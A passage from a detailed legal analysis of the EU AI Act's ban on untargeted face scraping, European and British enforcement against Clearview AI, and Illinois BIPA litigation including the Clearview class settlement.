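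The Commission's example closely resembles Clearview AI. A company's crawler searches social media for pictures with faces and saves each one with its web address and sometimes a location and a name. The company then computes and indexes face templates so that customers can search them with a photograph. The Commission adds that people do not consent to being included in such a database by posting pictures of themselves on social media.

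### What "untargeted" means

The Commission compares an untargeted scraper to a vacuum cleaner, because it takes as much as it can without looking for a particular person or group. The ban does not cover targeted scrapers, such as one that looks only for a single wanted criminal or one that searches social media for pictures that human traffickers have posted of their victims.

Obeying a website's robots.txt file does not make scraping targeted. A crawler that obeys the file skips some pages but still collects every face on the rest, whoever the people are. Under the GDPR's balancing test, by contrast, respecting a site owner's wishes can count in the scraper's favour.

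An operator also cannot avoid the ban by collecting faces one group at a time. If it gathers students in Ghent, then nurses in Lyon, and continues until it has most of the population, the database ends up much the same as if it had taken everybody at once. The Commission treats this as untargeted scraping, even though each step targets a defined group. If a system combines targeted and untargeted searches, only the untargeted ones are illegal.

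The Commission does not explain how large a "pre-defined group" can be. Zhu and colleagues started from about four million names when they collected faces for WebFace260M. A search for listed names is literally targeted, but a list of nearly everyone in a film database is very different from a list of trafficking victims, and a regulator could reasonably treat such a list as a way around the ban.

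### What falls outside

The clause covers only faces, so it does not apply to untargeted collection of voice samples. It also does not apply if no AI system is involved in the scraping, which could be a loophole. A company could download every picture on a list of websites with a simple script and use AI only afterwards, on its own servers, to find the faces and compute templates. The company would have a decent defence under the Commission's third condition, which refers to AI tools for scraping. But the Act's wording supports a good counterargument, because it covers AI systems that create databases *through* scraping, and the software that finds and indexes the faces arguably does that.

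The Commission treats reverse face search as targeted. In its example, a system receives a picture of someone and searches the internet for that face, and it is doubtful whether the matches form a database. This reasoning fits a search of live web pages much better than a face search engine that crawls the web in advance, because the operator of such an engine stores strangers' faces before anyone asks about a particular person.

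The ban also does not cover databases that existed before February 2025, unless someone expands them through AI scraping. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points to a possible gap, since police could keep searching such a database. The analysis also leaves open whether European police may use a database built outside the EU. The ban has no exception for police, unlike the Act's ban on live facial recognition in public places. The think tank expects the EU's data protection directive for police to close much of the gap, because police may process biometric data only when strictly necessary, a test that indiscriminately scraped faces would hardly meet. The AI Act does not apply to systems that agencies use exclusively for national security.

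According to the Commission, the ban does not cover training collections if they are not used to recognise people and "the persons are not identified". The Commission also exempts systems that collect faces to build models that generate fictitious people, because such systems would not lead to the recognition of anyone real.

### Six cases

| Case | Does the ban apply? | Deciding point |
|---|---|---|
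| A company's AI crawler collects every face it finds on social media, and customers search the collection with a photograph | Yes | All four conditions hold |
| The company collects one town at a time until it covers most of a country | Yes | The result is the same as collecting everyone at once |
| A shopping centre's AI system copies every face from its cameras into a file that guards can search | Probably | CCTV counts as a source, and nobody chose the people in advance |
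| Ana uploads her photo, and a service looks for her face on live web pages and stores nothing | No | The search is for one person, and there is no database |
| A developer scrapes a hundred million portraits to train a generator of invented faces | No | Nobody uses the collection to recognise people |
| A face recognition company scrapes millions of faces, trains a model, then deletes the pictures and templates | Probably not, if it never identifies the people | The exclusion for training collections |

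The recognition company's case is the hardest. The company uses AI and takes its pictures from the internet without targeting particular people, so the outcome depends on whether it ever has a facial recognition database.

There is a good argument that the ban covers a company that sorts scraped faces into one folder per person. To do this, the company computes a template for each face and compares templates to find likely matches, which is what the Commission's definition describes. For a few weeks it may hold nearly everything a search service would need. A database counts even if it is temporary, and it only has to be capable of recognising people, so deleting the files afterwards would not undo the breach.

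However, the Commission expressly excludes from the ban training collections in which the persons are not identified, and it does not limit this exclusion to image generators. If "the persons" means the people in the pictures, the company is probably safe as long as it has no names and uses the templates only for sorting. A collection built from a list of names, like MS-Celeb-1M, would not qualify.

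BioDiritto's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices*, a summary of the adopted guidelines on an Italian legal site, describes the exclusion more narrowly, as covering datasets used only to train or test *systems* that do not identify real people. No face recognition developer could meet that condition, because its product is meant to identify real people. The Commission's February wording fits the first reading better, because its condition is about the people in the database.

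Even then, a regulator might decide that sorting Ana's pictures into an unnamed folder identifies her. The EDPB took a similar view of a shop that recognises returning customers without knowing their names. A company that keeps its templates after training would take a much bigger risk because it would have a searchable collection and no obvious training reason to keep it.

### The ban leaves most training alone

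Critics can fairly object that the ban covers searchable databases but leaves most AI training untouched. In both cases, a crawler takes Ana's picture from her friend's album and nobody tells her. Developers can still scrape millions of strangers' faces to make a recognition model more accurate, then sell the model to customers who compile their own databases by lawful means. The Future of Privacy Forum also argues that excluding image generators from the ban may not account for increasingly sophisticated deepfakes.

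EU legislators have since dealt with part of the deepfake problem by banning AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The ban applies from December 2026 (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*). It restricts what a system produces but not whose pictures developers collect to train it.

It seems reasonable to treat databases more harshly than training. A stranger with a photo of Ana can use a recognition database to find out who she is, but cannot do this with a trained model alone. An absolute ban also allows no safeguards or exceptions, so it makes sense to keep it for uses that legislators consider unacceptable in any form. The GDPR still applies to training. Article 5(8) of the AI Act preserves prohibitions in other EU law, and the Future of Privacy Forum considers the GDPR the most comprehensive protection against facial recognition.

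This reply is right about the law, but it gives Ana less assurance than it seems to. A recognition developer can still argue its case under Articles 6 and 9 of the GDPR, and a regulator could reject its arguments only after an investigation. The ban spares regulators most of that work for searchable databases, and it's hard to see why a company that computes face templates of millions of strangers for training should have so much more opportunity to defend itself.

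### No legal basis under the GDPR

In paragraph 238, the Commission states that untargeted scraping to build or expand recognition databases would be unlawful under EU data protection law, and that operators could not rely on any legal basis in the GDPR, the parallel rules for EU institutions or the directive for police.

The GDPR contains no list of forbidden databases, so the Commission's opinion is more categorical than the regulation's text. The opinion does not bind the national data protection authorities that enforce the GDPR against companies, but regulators in several countries had already reached much the same result against Clearview AI.

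The Commission's statement also makes two of the exclusions less useful to companies. It applies whether or not the scraper used AI, so a company that filled its recognition database with a simple script would escape the AI Act ban but still face a claim of unlawful processing. Operators of older databases must also comply with data protection law, and would have to explain how they lawfully obtained the faces. The statement covers only recognition databases, not training collections.

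### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking the ban is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, Article 99(6) of the Act makes the maximum the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000 under the AI Act, while the GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million for its most serious breaches.

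National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban against most companies, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it against EU institutions. The Commission's AI Office alone oversees most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. A stand-alone face search company would normally answer to a national authority. Authorities can order a company to correct, withdraw or recall an illegal system, generally within 15 working days, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026).

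Enforcement started well after the ban. The penalty rules took effect in August 2025, as Paul, Weiss' *European Commission publishes guidance on prohibited AI practices* explains, but the rules on enforcing the prohibitions applied only from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 member states were still designating their authorities, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). For that report, the Commission reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents and proposed no change to the scraping clause, though it acknowledged a lack of practical experience with the prohibitions.

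Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices in September, covering telemarketing and other sectors (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). No authority appears to have announced a case under the face-scraping clause by early December 2026. Four months is a short time for that, and the first complaint may still have to be made. Article 85 of the Act lets anyone with grounds to suspect a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, so Ana could complain without first proving that her face is in the database.

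## What European and British regulators have achieved against Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company that sells searches of faces scraped from the web, is the main test of whether European regulators can enforce their rules against a foreign company. Between 2022 and 2024, Italy, the United Kingdom, Greece, France and the Netherlands demanded about €105 million from it in fines and penalties. Nobody has reported that Clearview paid any of it.

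### What Clearview collects and sells

A British tribunal made findings about Clearview's technology in 2023, and the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc* (2025) reproduces them. Clearview's crawlers copy pictures from public web pages, and software discards the ones without a face. For each remaining picture, the company stores the image, a face template, the page address, nearby text, the name and description of any social media profile, and any camera data left in the file. It stores the templates of similar faces close together to make searching faster.

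Clearview's crawlers do not access password-protected pages. Its own general crawler skips sites whose robots.txt file excludes search engines, but contractors who scrape single websites for Clearview ignore these files. The French regulator found that the company also takes stills from online videos and does not filter out images of children.

A customer uploads a photograph and gets up to 120 similar pictures, each with a link to the page it came from and a green or amber circle showing how close the likeness is. The customer, not the software, decides whether two pictures show the same person. Clearview also keeps the uploaded photograph.

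In October 2022 Clearview's database held over 20 billion images, and the tribunal heard an estimate that it was growing by 75 million a day. According to noyb, Clearview has since claimed to have more than 60 billion images.

Clearview's past users include Walmart and Bank of America as well as police forces and security agencies, according to noyb. British organisations made 721 searches while trying the service between June 2019 and March 2020. The Metropolitan Police and the Ministry of Defence were among its former clients, according to the law firm Travers Smith. By the time the British regulator acted in 2022, Clearview's customers were in the United States and other countries, including Panama, Brazil, Mexico and the Dominican Republic.

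### How the GDPR reaches a company with no European office

Under Article 3, the GDPR covers any organisation with an establishment in the EU for what it does in the context of that establishment's activities. Article 3(2) adds organisations without one if their processing relates to offering goods or services to people in the EU or, under point (b), to "the monitoring of their behaviour" within the EU. The UK GDPR has equivalent rules for people in the UK.

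Clearview maintains that it has no place of business or customers in the EU and does nothing else that would bring it under the GDPR, The Paypers reported. If it has no place of business or customers there, the GDPR applies only if its work relates to monitoring people in the EU. There is a serious argument that it does not. The EDPB's guidelines on territorial scope accept that collecting or analysing people's data online does not automatically count as monitoring, and that the controller's purpose and any later profiling matter. Clearview can argue that its face matches identify people without showing what they do.

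CNIL's *Restricted Committee Deliberation No. SAN-2022-019 of 17 October 2022 concerning CLEARVIEW AI* (2022) gives the most detailed answer from an EU authority on whether Clearview's processing is "related to" monitoring people's behaviour. The CNIL reasoned that the words "related to" mean monitoring need not be the company's purpose. It then considered the search results. If an officer in Panama uploaded a picture of Ana, the results might include her friend's beach album and a running club's web page, which together would show where she went on holiday and what she does at weekends. The CNIL considered this a behavioural profile. It added that posting a photograph is itself behaviour, because it reflects a choice about how much to reveal, and that a customer can repeat a search later to see what has changed.

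This argument is convincing for people who have been searched for, but less obviously so for the billions in the database whom nobody has ever looked up. The CNIL dealt with this by assessing collection, storage and search together, since they all serve the same product.

A company with a main establishment in the EU normally deals with one lead authority for its cross-border activities. Clearview has no European office, so each national authority can investigate and fine it for what it does to people in that country.

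### What the authorities found

Italy's authority, the Garante, opened its investigation after press reports and then received complaints from individuals and campaign groups. The EDPB's summary, *Facial recognition* (2022), reports that the Garante rejected legitimate interest as a legal basis and found a breach of Article 9. It also found that Clearview had failed to tell people that it held their data, answer access requests on time, or appoint a representative in the EU. Clearview also broke the rules on using data only for the purpose of collection and keeping them no longer than necessary.

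The Greek case began with an access request from Marina Zacharopoulou, and the regulator found that Clearview had broken Article 15, among other violations. Vumetric's *Clearview AI gets third €20 million fine for illegal data collection* (2022) dates the fine to July 2022 and describes the violations as the same as those in Italy and France.

The French decision was narrower. DataGuidance lists breaches of Articles 6, 12, 15, 17 and 31 of the GDPR, which cover legal basis, the handling of requests, access, erasure and cooperation with the regulator. The CNIL classed Clearview's templates as biometric data, but the list doesn't include Article 9 or the notice duty in Article 14. The breach of Article 6 was enough for the CNIL to order Clearview to stop.

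People complained to the CNIL that they had trouble getting Clearview to give them access to their data or erase it. According to CNIL's *Facial recognition 20 million euros penalty against CLEARVIEW AI* (2022), Clearview answered such requests partially or not at all. It also gave the regulator very partial answers to a questionnaire in 2020, did not respond to a formal order in November 2021 or to two reminders, and sent nobody to the hearing.

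The Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated Clearview on its own initiative. It found that the company processed biometric data without a proper legal basis (Library of Congress, *Face-Recognition Company Clearview AI Fined for Violating EU’s General Data Protection Regulation*, 2024). Clearview also did not tell people that their photographs were in its database, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The company did not help people in the Netherlands use their right of access either (EDPB, *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*).

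In the United Kingdom, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found breaches of Articles 6, 9, 14 and 15, and of the rights to correction, erasure and objection. Clearview had also not carried out a data protection impact assessment, the written risk analysis that the law requires before high-risk processing. The ICO ordered it to stop obtaining and using UK residents' publicly available data and to delete the data it already held, Local Government Lawyer reported in *ICO imposes £7.5m monetary penalty on facial recognition database company*.

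After a single complaint, Austria's data protection authority found that Clearview AI had breached Articles 5, 6, 9 and 27 of the GDPR. The EDPB's *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023) mentions no fine.

| Country | Decided | Fine | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 10 February 2022 | €20 million | Stop collecting and using data on people in Italy, delete them, appoint an EU representative |
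| United Kingdom | 18 May 2022 | £7,552,800 (about €9 million) | Stop obtaining and using UK residents' data, delete them |
| Greece | July 2022 | €20 million | Delete biometric data |
| France | 17 October 2022 | €20 million, plus a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 | Stop collecting, delete data on people in France within two months |
| Austria | 10 May 2023 | None | Delete the complainant's data, appoint an EU representative |
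| Netherlands | 16 May 2024 | €30.5 million | Four orders to end continuing breaches, with penalties of up to €5.1 million |

These authorities agreed that Clearview had no legal basis for its database, as did the Hamburg authority in the case of Matthias Marx. Clearview did not challenge the EU decisions, so no court in the EU has tested their reasoning. The company has gone to court only in the United Kingdom.

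### The British case, 2022 to 2025

Clearview appealed to the First-tier Tribunal in June 2022, disputing both the breaches and the ICO's power to act against it. The tribunal first considered whether the ICO had that power.

In October 2023 the tribunal ruled for Clearview, although it accepted much of the ICO's case on monitoring. It reasoned that a description of behaviour normally includes a verb for what someone is doing, as in "Ana is running a race in Ghent" but not "Ana has brown hair". The sample search results in evidence revealed people's relationships and jobs, whether they smoked or drank, and whether the police had arrested them. Police officers who used the service to learn such things were therefore monitoring behaviour, even if they searched only once.

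The tribunal did not think Clearview itself monitored anyone, because sorting templates is an automated mathematical exercise that takes no account of what people do. But Clearview's processing was related to its customers' monitoring, which was enough to bring it within Article 3.

The tribunal ruled for Clearview under Article 2 of the GDPR, which excludes activities outside the scope of EU law, because the company's customers were foreign police and security agencies.

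The ICO appealed, and on 6 October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal overturned the ruling. They held that the Article 2 exclusion covers only matters over which EU member states have kept control, so it does not protect a private company merely because its customers are foreign police forces. The judges also read Article 3 more broadly than the first tribunal had. They held that monitoring can consist of automatically collecting, sorting and storing data so that somebody may later profile a person, even if no human is watching. They also held that a company's processing can be related to monitoring that another organisation carries out.

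On this reading, Clearview starts monitoring Ana when it stores her picture for future searches. This partly answers the objection about people whom nobody has looked up, though critics could fairly say it stretches the ordinary meaning of "monitoring".

The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law. It sent that question back to the First-tier Tribunal and told that tribunal to treat the ICO as having had the power to issue its fine and order. On 19 December 2025 the Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

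### The three grounds in the Court of Appeal

The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) sets out the grounds of appeal using the written argument of Privacy International, a campaign group supporting the ICO. Rijo did not have Clearview's written argument, so its position on some points comes from an opponent's account or from the earlier rulings.

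Clearview says that it does not itself monitor people in the UK, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. The first tribunal's view of indexing helps Clearview, since a template doesn't record what a person was doing. The ICO, with Privacy International's support, defends the Upper Tribunal's finding that monitoring doesn't require a human watcher. The ICO can also point out that Clearview stores much more than templates, including captions, profile descriptions and links that describe what people were doing.

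In the earlier proceedings, Clearview argued that Article 3 of the GDPR covers only processing related to a company's own monitoring, not monitoring by its customers. The ICO pointed out that the article refers to "the monitoring" and not "their monitoring", and argued that a company could otherwise avoid the GDPR by collecting the data itself and leaving the monitoring to somebody else. Both British tribunals accepted the ICO's view, which seems the stronger one because Clearview's whole business is collecting data for others to use in monitoring.

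Clearview argues that serving foreign governments takes its processing outside the UK GDPR. It relies on comity, the respect that states owe to one another's sovereign acts, and says that regulating work bound up with a foreign police force's investigations would interfere with that state. Privacy International replies that only governments can claim this protection. Barristers at 5 Essex Chambers summarise the law similarly, saying that immunity covers people who exercise a state's authority on its behalf but not commercial activities. Accepting Clearview's argument would also have an odd result, because a company could scrape the faces of everyone in Britain without restriction as long as it sold them only to governments abroad.

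Clearview does not claim protection for any monitoring of its own, so according to Privacy International its appeal must fail if the court finds that Clearview itself monitors people. If the court finds otherwise, Clearview must still show either that its processing is unrelated to its customers' monitoring or that serving foreign states exempts it.

Burt reports Clearview's argument that an order to delete data could end its business, which may be less exaggerated than it sounds. In January 2022 only about 2% of the images in the database carried location data, which shows where a picture was taken, not where the person in it lives. After a US settlement in May 2022, Clearview blocked pictures whose location data pointed to Illinois and stopped making templates from websites with words like "Chicago" in their addresses. A similar filter for Britain would miss a London teacher's portrait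 posted without location data on a global social network. To comply fully, Clearview would probably have to delete far more than the pictures of UK residents, or check where billions of people live.

That is a practical difficulty but a weak reason to excuse the company, which created the problem by collecting people's faces without recording whose they were.

The Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal will still have to hear the dispute about the breaches themselves, more than four and a half years after the fine.

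### What Clearview paid, deleted and changed

The British fine is still in dispute. According to CyberInsider, Clearview neither paid the fines in the EU cases nor stopped processing Europeans' data. Its database roughly tripled after October 2022, although France had just ordered it to stop collecting data and Italy had done so months earlier.

France's regulator, the CNIL, gave Clearview two months to comply with its order, after which the company would owe €100,000 a day, as Table.Media's *CNIL imposes maximum fine on Clearview AI* (2022) reported. In 2023 the CNIL demanded €5.2 million, or 52 days of penalties. Fortune (2024) describes this as a fine for not paying the first one, but DataGuidance attributes it to Clearview's failure to comply with the order, which fits the sum much better. A daily penalty gives a company a strong reason to comply if the regulator can collect it, but this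 one added to a debt that Clearview was already ignoring.

The Dutch authority also attached penalties to its orders, and noted that earlier fines did not seem to have changed Clearview's behaviour. Clearview did not formally object and so lost its right to appeal, according to Privacy Laws & Business. Tech Monitor reported that the company nevertheless called the decision "unlawful, devoid of due process and is unenforceable".

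Clearview's argument that European fines are unenforceable against it has some merit. A European regulator can seize money or property only with the help of its own legal system or another country's courts. No one has identified a European bank account or office belonging to Clearview, and American courts traditionally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments. The AI Act's ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping would be hard to enforce against the company for the same reasons.

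The decisions have probably affected Clearview's potential customers more than the company itself. Aleid Wolfsen, who chairs the Dutch authority, warned Dutch organisations that using the service is illegal and that they could expect heavy fines. Broersma similarly argues in *Clearview AI Fined £7.5m Over Facial Recognition Data* that the British penalties may be hard to collect but limit the company's ability to sell outside the United States. It is unclear how much business Clearview has lost as a result. Its British trial ended in March 2020, two months after the New York Times exposed the company and two years before the first of these fines.

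Ana gains only limited protection. Police in her own country would now take a serious legal risk by searching Clearview's database, but officers elsewhere can still search it and find her.

### Pursuing the managers

Because Clearview has little to lose in Europe, regulators and campaigners have turned to the people who run it. In September 2024 the Dutch authority announced that it would investigate whether it could fine the company's directors personally. Wolfsen explained that directors are liable if they know of a breach, have the power to stop it and consciously let it continue. After several published decisions, their knowledge should be easy to prove, but collecting a fine would again be difficult unless a director has assets in Europe. The authority does not appear to have announced a result. In an October 2025 review of the enforcement record, noyb complained that EU authorities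 had still found no way to enforce their fines and bans.

On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers with Austrian prosecutors. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and section 63 of Austria's Data Protection Act makes certain breaches a crime. Unlike a fine, a criminal case can lead to prison sentences for individuals. Prosecutors can also use the EU's arrangements for cross-border criminal cases, so an executive could face arrest on a trip to Europe.

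The complaint does not oblige the prosecutors to bring charges, and they do not appear to have announced any step by early December 2026. Even if they obtained a conviction, executives could avoid prison by staying out of Europe, though that would inconvenience them much more personally than an unpaid fine against the company.

### Companies with business in Europe

European data protection law can stop some scrapers, although it has not stopped Clearview. KASPR, which sold scraped contact details, deleted its database when the CNIL threatened it with a penalty of €10,000 a day, a tenth of the daily penalty that Clearview ignored. Bisnode fought the Polish regulator in court, but it could not simply disregard an order while it earned its revenue in Poland. Both companies had European business to protect, but two companies are too few to show how a large AI developer would respond.

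Developers of image generators and face recognition software often have much more to lose than KASPR did. They may have European offices, paying customers and contracts with airports or banks, and regulators can collect fines from them or order them to stop. But the rulings against Clearview would not automatically apply to them. Those rulings concern a service that identifies strangers on request, and no authority had to decide whether a company may use scraped faces only to train a model. A company that did only that could still make its own arguments under Articles 6 and 9.

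A foreign developer may have a better jurisdiction argument than Clearview. Suppose an American laboratory scrapes Ana's holiday picture, trains a model on it and then deletes the picture. The laboratory has no European office and offers its model only in the United States. Even under the Upper Tribunal's broad definition, monitoring must be done with a view to possible later profiling, and the laboratory never meant to profile Ana. Its customers may use the model to watch people, but probably not her. The GDPR might therefore not apply to the laboratory.

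If the laboratory starts selling the model in the EU, regulators could rely on the part of Article 3(2) about offering goods or services to people in the EU. They could argue that training relates to that offer because the product could not exist without it. The laboratory might reply that it scraped Ana's picture before it planned to sell there. That reply would be weaker for a developer that keeps the pictures and trains each new version on them while selling to Europeans.

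## Consent laws in the United States and Canada

European regulators have struggled to reach Clearview AI because its business is in the United States. American courts can reach it easily, but the United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. Whether Ana could stop a company there from measuring her face would depend mostly on which state she lived in. Illinois has the strongest law.

### What BIPA requires

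The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 covers retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of "hand or face geometry", along with information based on any of these that a company uses to identify someone. It explicitly excludes photographs, so copying a photograph does not in itself violate the Act. Google, Facebook and the photo-printing company Shutterfly argued that scans made from photographs were therefore excluded as well. Federal judges rejected this argument because the definition does not depend on how a company obtains the scan. A scraper's duties under the Act begin when software computes a face template.

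Before a private company collects the scan, it must tell the person in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and get a written release. It must also publish a schedule for destroying the data. As the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois explains in *In re Clearview AI, Inc., Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a separate clause forbids companies to sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data. That clause has no exception for people who consent.

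BIPA has no balancing test like the GDPR's for legitimate interests, and no general research exemption. Scrapers have no practical way to ask strangers for consent first, so the consent rule nearly bans measuring Illinois residents' scraped faces. But the Act does not cover government bodies or contractors working for Illinois state and local agencies.

Individuals can sue, and the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that they need not show any harm beyond the violation itself. They can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if these are higher, plus legal fees. A court can also order the company to stop. Most European complainants depend on a regulator to take such action.

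### The Diversity in Faces lawsuits

In 2020 Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, two Illinois residents whose photographs were in IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, sued IBM for making it and Microsoft and Amazon for downloading it. The dataset contains nearly a million Flickr faces with measurements attached.

These cases tested whether BIPA applies to training data, and in principle it does. A federal judge in Illinois let most of the claims against IBM go ahead in 2020. In Seattle, Judge James Robart also refused to dismiss the claim that Microsoft had obtained face scans without consent. But he dismissed the claim that Microsoft had profited from the scans, because the plaintiffs did not allege that it gave its customers access to them. On this reading, a developer that uses face data to improve a product does not "profit" from the data in the sense BIPA forbids, unless the data are effectively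 part of what it sells.

The remaining claims against Microsoft and Amazon failed in October 2022 because of where the companies had acted. Illinois statutes do not apply outside the state unless the legislature clearly intended them to, and BIPA contains no statement of that intent. Courts therefore ask whether the relevant events took place "primarily and substantially" in Illinois. They consider where the plaintiff lives, the harm occurred, the parties communicated and the company carried out its policy.

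At Microsoft, a contractor in Washington state and an intern in New York downloaded the dataset but judged it unsuitable for their work and did not use it. Vance and Janecyk lived in Illinois and had uploaded their pictures there, but Robart did not think this was enough.

This disadvantages the people pictured, because a scraper almost never deals with them directly and nearly everything it does happens wherever its engineers and servers are. A laboratory in California could measure the faces of everyone in Chicago and have a decent defence. Other outcomes are possible, though, since two of the factors concern the plaintiff's home and the place of harm. In a 2019 case about Facebook's photo tagging, a federal appeals court thought it reasonable to infer that BIPA protects people in Illinois even if some of the activity happens elsewhere. But Facebook was running a service that people in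 the state used, which is a much stronger connection to Illinois than a downloaded file.

### Whether a template must be able to identify someone

In the United States, the dispute is about whether a template *can* identify anyone, whereas in Europe it is about whether a developer computes templates *for the purpose of* identifying people. The leading American case is *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), whose facts are close to Ana's. Clayton Zellmer had no Facebook account, but his friends posted pictures of him there.

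Facebook's software cropped each face in a new picture and turned it into a list of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of users who had switched on tag suggestions, and suggested a name if one matched. It then deleted the signature. Zellmer had no stored template, so the software could not match his face to a name.

The trial judge had ruled for Meta partly on the grounds that it would be unreasonable to expect a company to get consent from people it has no dealings with. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning and held that BIPA protects non-users too. Meta still won, because the court held that BIPA covers only scans that can identify a person, and according to the evidence, nobody could identify Zellmer from a signature.

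The first half of the ruling would help Ana, since a scraper could not defend itself by arguing that it had no relationship with her. The second half gives developers an argument, but probably a weaker one than Meta's, because a template kept beside a folder of somebody's pictures is quite different from a signature that software discards within moments and never links to anyone. If a new photograph of Ana would match the templates in her folder, those templates can help identify her, even if the folder has no name.

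The test is also odd because whether a list of numbers is a biometric identifier may depend on what else the company stores. Facebook computed the same kind of numbers for Zellmer as for users it recognised, and the only difference was whether it had something to compare them with. Illinois courts are not bound by the Ninth Circuit's view of their state's law.

### One payment per person

In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held, in a case against the White Castle restaurant chain, that a company commits a separate violation each time it scans someone. The court acknowledged that the resulting damages could ruin companies, and left it to the legislature to fix. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one award of damages when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

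On 1 April 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled in *Clay v. Union Pacific* that the limit applies to lawsuits already under way in 2024. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that the court treated the amendment as a change to remedies because it altered the section on damages but not the duties. The judges added that the statutory sums are maximums and that a court may award less.

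Suppose a company recklessly computed templates from 30 pictures of Ana, who now lives in Chicago. Under the old rule, she could have claimed up to 30 × $5,000 = $150,000. Now she could expect at most $5,000. Face training sets usually contain many pictures of each person, so the change greatly reduces the damages their makers could owe.

The totals can still be huge. A class action over face scans in Apple's Photos app could cost the company up to $32.5 billion, as Young (2026) reports in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*. That equals $5,000 each for 6.5 million people. In October, a judge largely refused to end the case before trial, according to Holland (2026) in *Apple can’t escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*.

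### The class action against Clearview

The first federal lawsuit against Clearview arrived on 22 January 2020, four days after the New York Times exposed the company. Judges eventually combined eleven cases in Chicago, before Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face was in the database, with separate subclasses for four states:

- Illinois residents claimed under BIPA.
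- California residents relied on unfair competition law, rules against commercial use of a person's likeness, and the state constitution's right to privacy.
- New York residents used a civil rights law on names and portraits, and Virginia residents a similar law plus one on computer crime.
- Everyone else had only a claim that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself and a request for a ruling that it had broken the law.

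BIPA was the only one of these laws written for biometric data, and the others had never produced a judgment about face recognition.

The plaintiffs' main problem was that Clearview had little money. Paying $1,000 each to 225,000 successful Illinois claimants would have used up the company's entire estimated value of $225 million. Wayne Andersen, a retired judge, mediated settlement talks, which failed in 2022 because Clearview could not afford the large payment the plaintiffs wanted. The talks resumed in 2023 on the basis that people in the database would get a share of the company's value instead.

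Under the settlement, the class would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, worth about $51.75 million in January 2024. The class would be paid if Clearview went public or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to someone else or, by 30 September 2027, demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's final approval. Lawyers would take 39.1%. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of the rest, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia five, and every other claimant one.

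For example, suppose Clearview paid out $51.75 million, leaving about $31.5 million after the lawyers' share. Suppose also that 20,000 people claimed from Illinois, 20,000 from the other three states and 60,000 from the rest of the country. Ignoring smaller costs, an Illinois claimant would get about $875, a Californian about $440 and a Texan about $88. The total of 100,000 claims is within the range of 65,000 to 125,000 valid claims that the administrator expected.

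Clearview did not know who was in its database, so nobody could write to the people in it. The administrator instead bought online advertisements and search listings, and estimated that they reached 70% of American adults. European collectors raise much the same difficulty about notices, but here the court made sure somebody at least tried to reach people.

### Objections from states and class members

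None of the eight original class representatives, including Steven Vance, agreed to the settlement. The lead lawyers replaced them with four people who did. Sixteen class members objected, and 1,008 opted out. Vermont led 22 states and the District of Columbia in opposing the settlement.

The most common complaint was that Clearview could carry on as before. One objector, Lee, told the court she did not care if the company went bankrupt, because she wanted "the bad behavior to be stopped". The states also thought people might give up their claims and get nothing. On appeal, they argued that a deal without an injunction should at least let everyone in the class opt out of the database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

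Judge Coleman approved the settlement on 20 March 2025. Two members of the nationwide class, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed with the help of the consumer group Public Citizen. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* argues that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they had sued over.

### What the Seventh Circuit decided

On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set the approval aside, although it rejected most of the objectors' arguments. Judge Hamilton's opinion (2026), *In re: Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, addresses three points.

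The court accepted that a fair settlement could leave out an injunction. Only the Illinois subclass could sue under BIPA, and Clearview had already agreed, in a separate settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), to give private companies access only in compliance with that law. The nationwide claim was speculative because Clearview had taken pictures that were already public, and the objectors could not name a biometric class action in which such a claim had led to an injunction.

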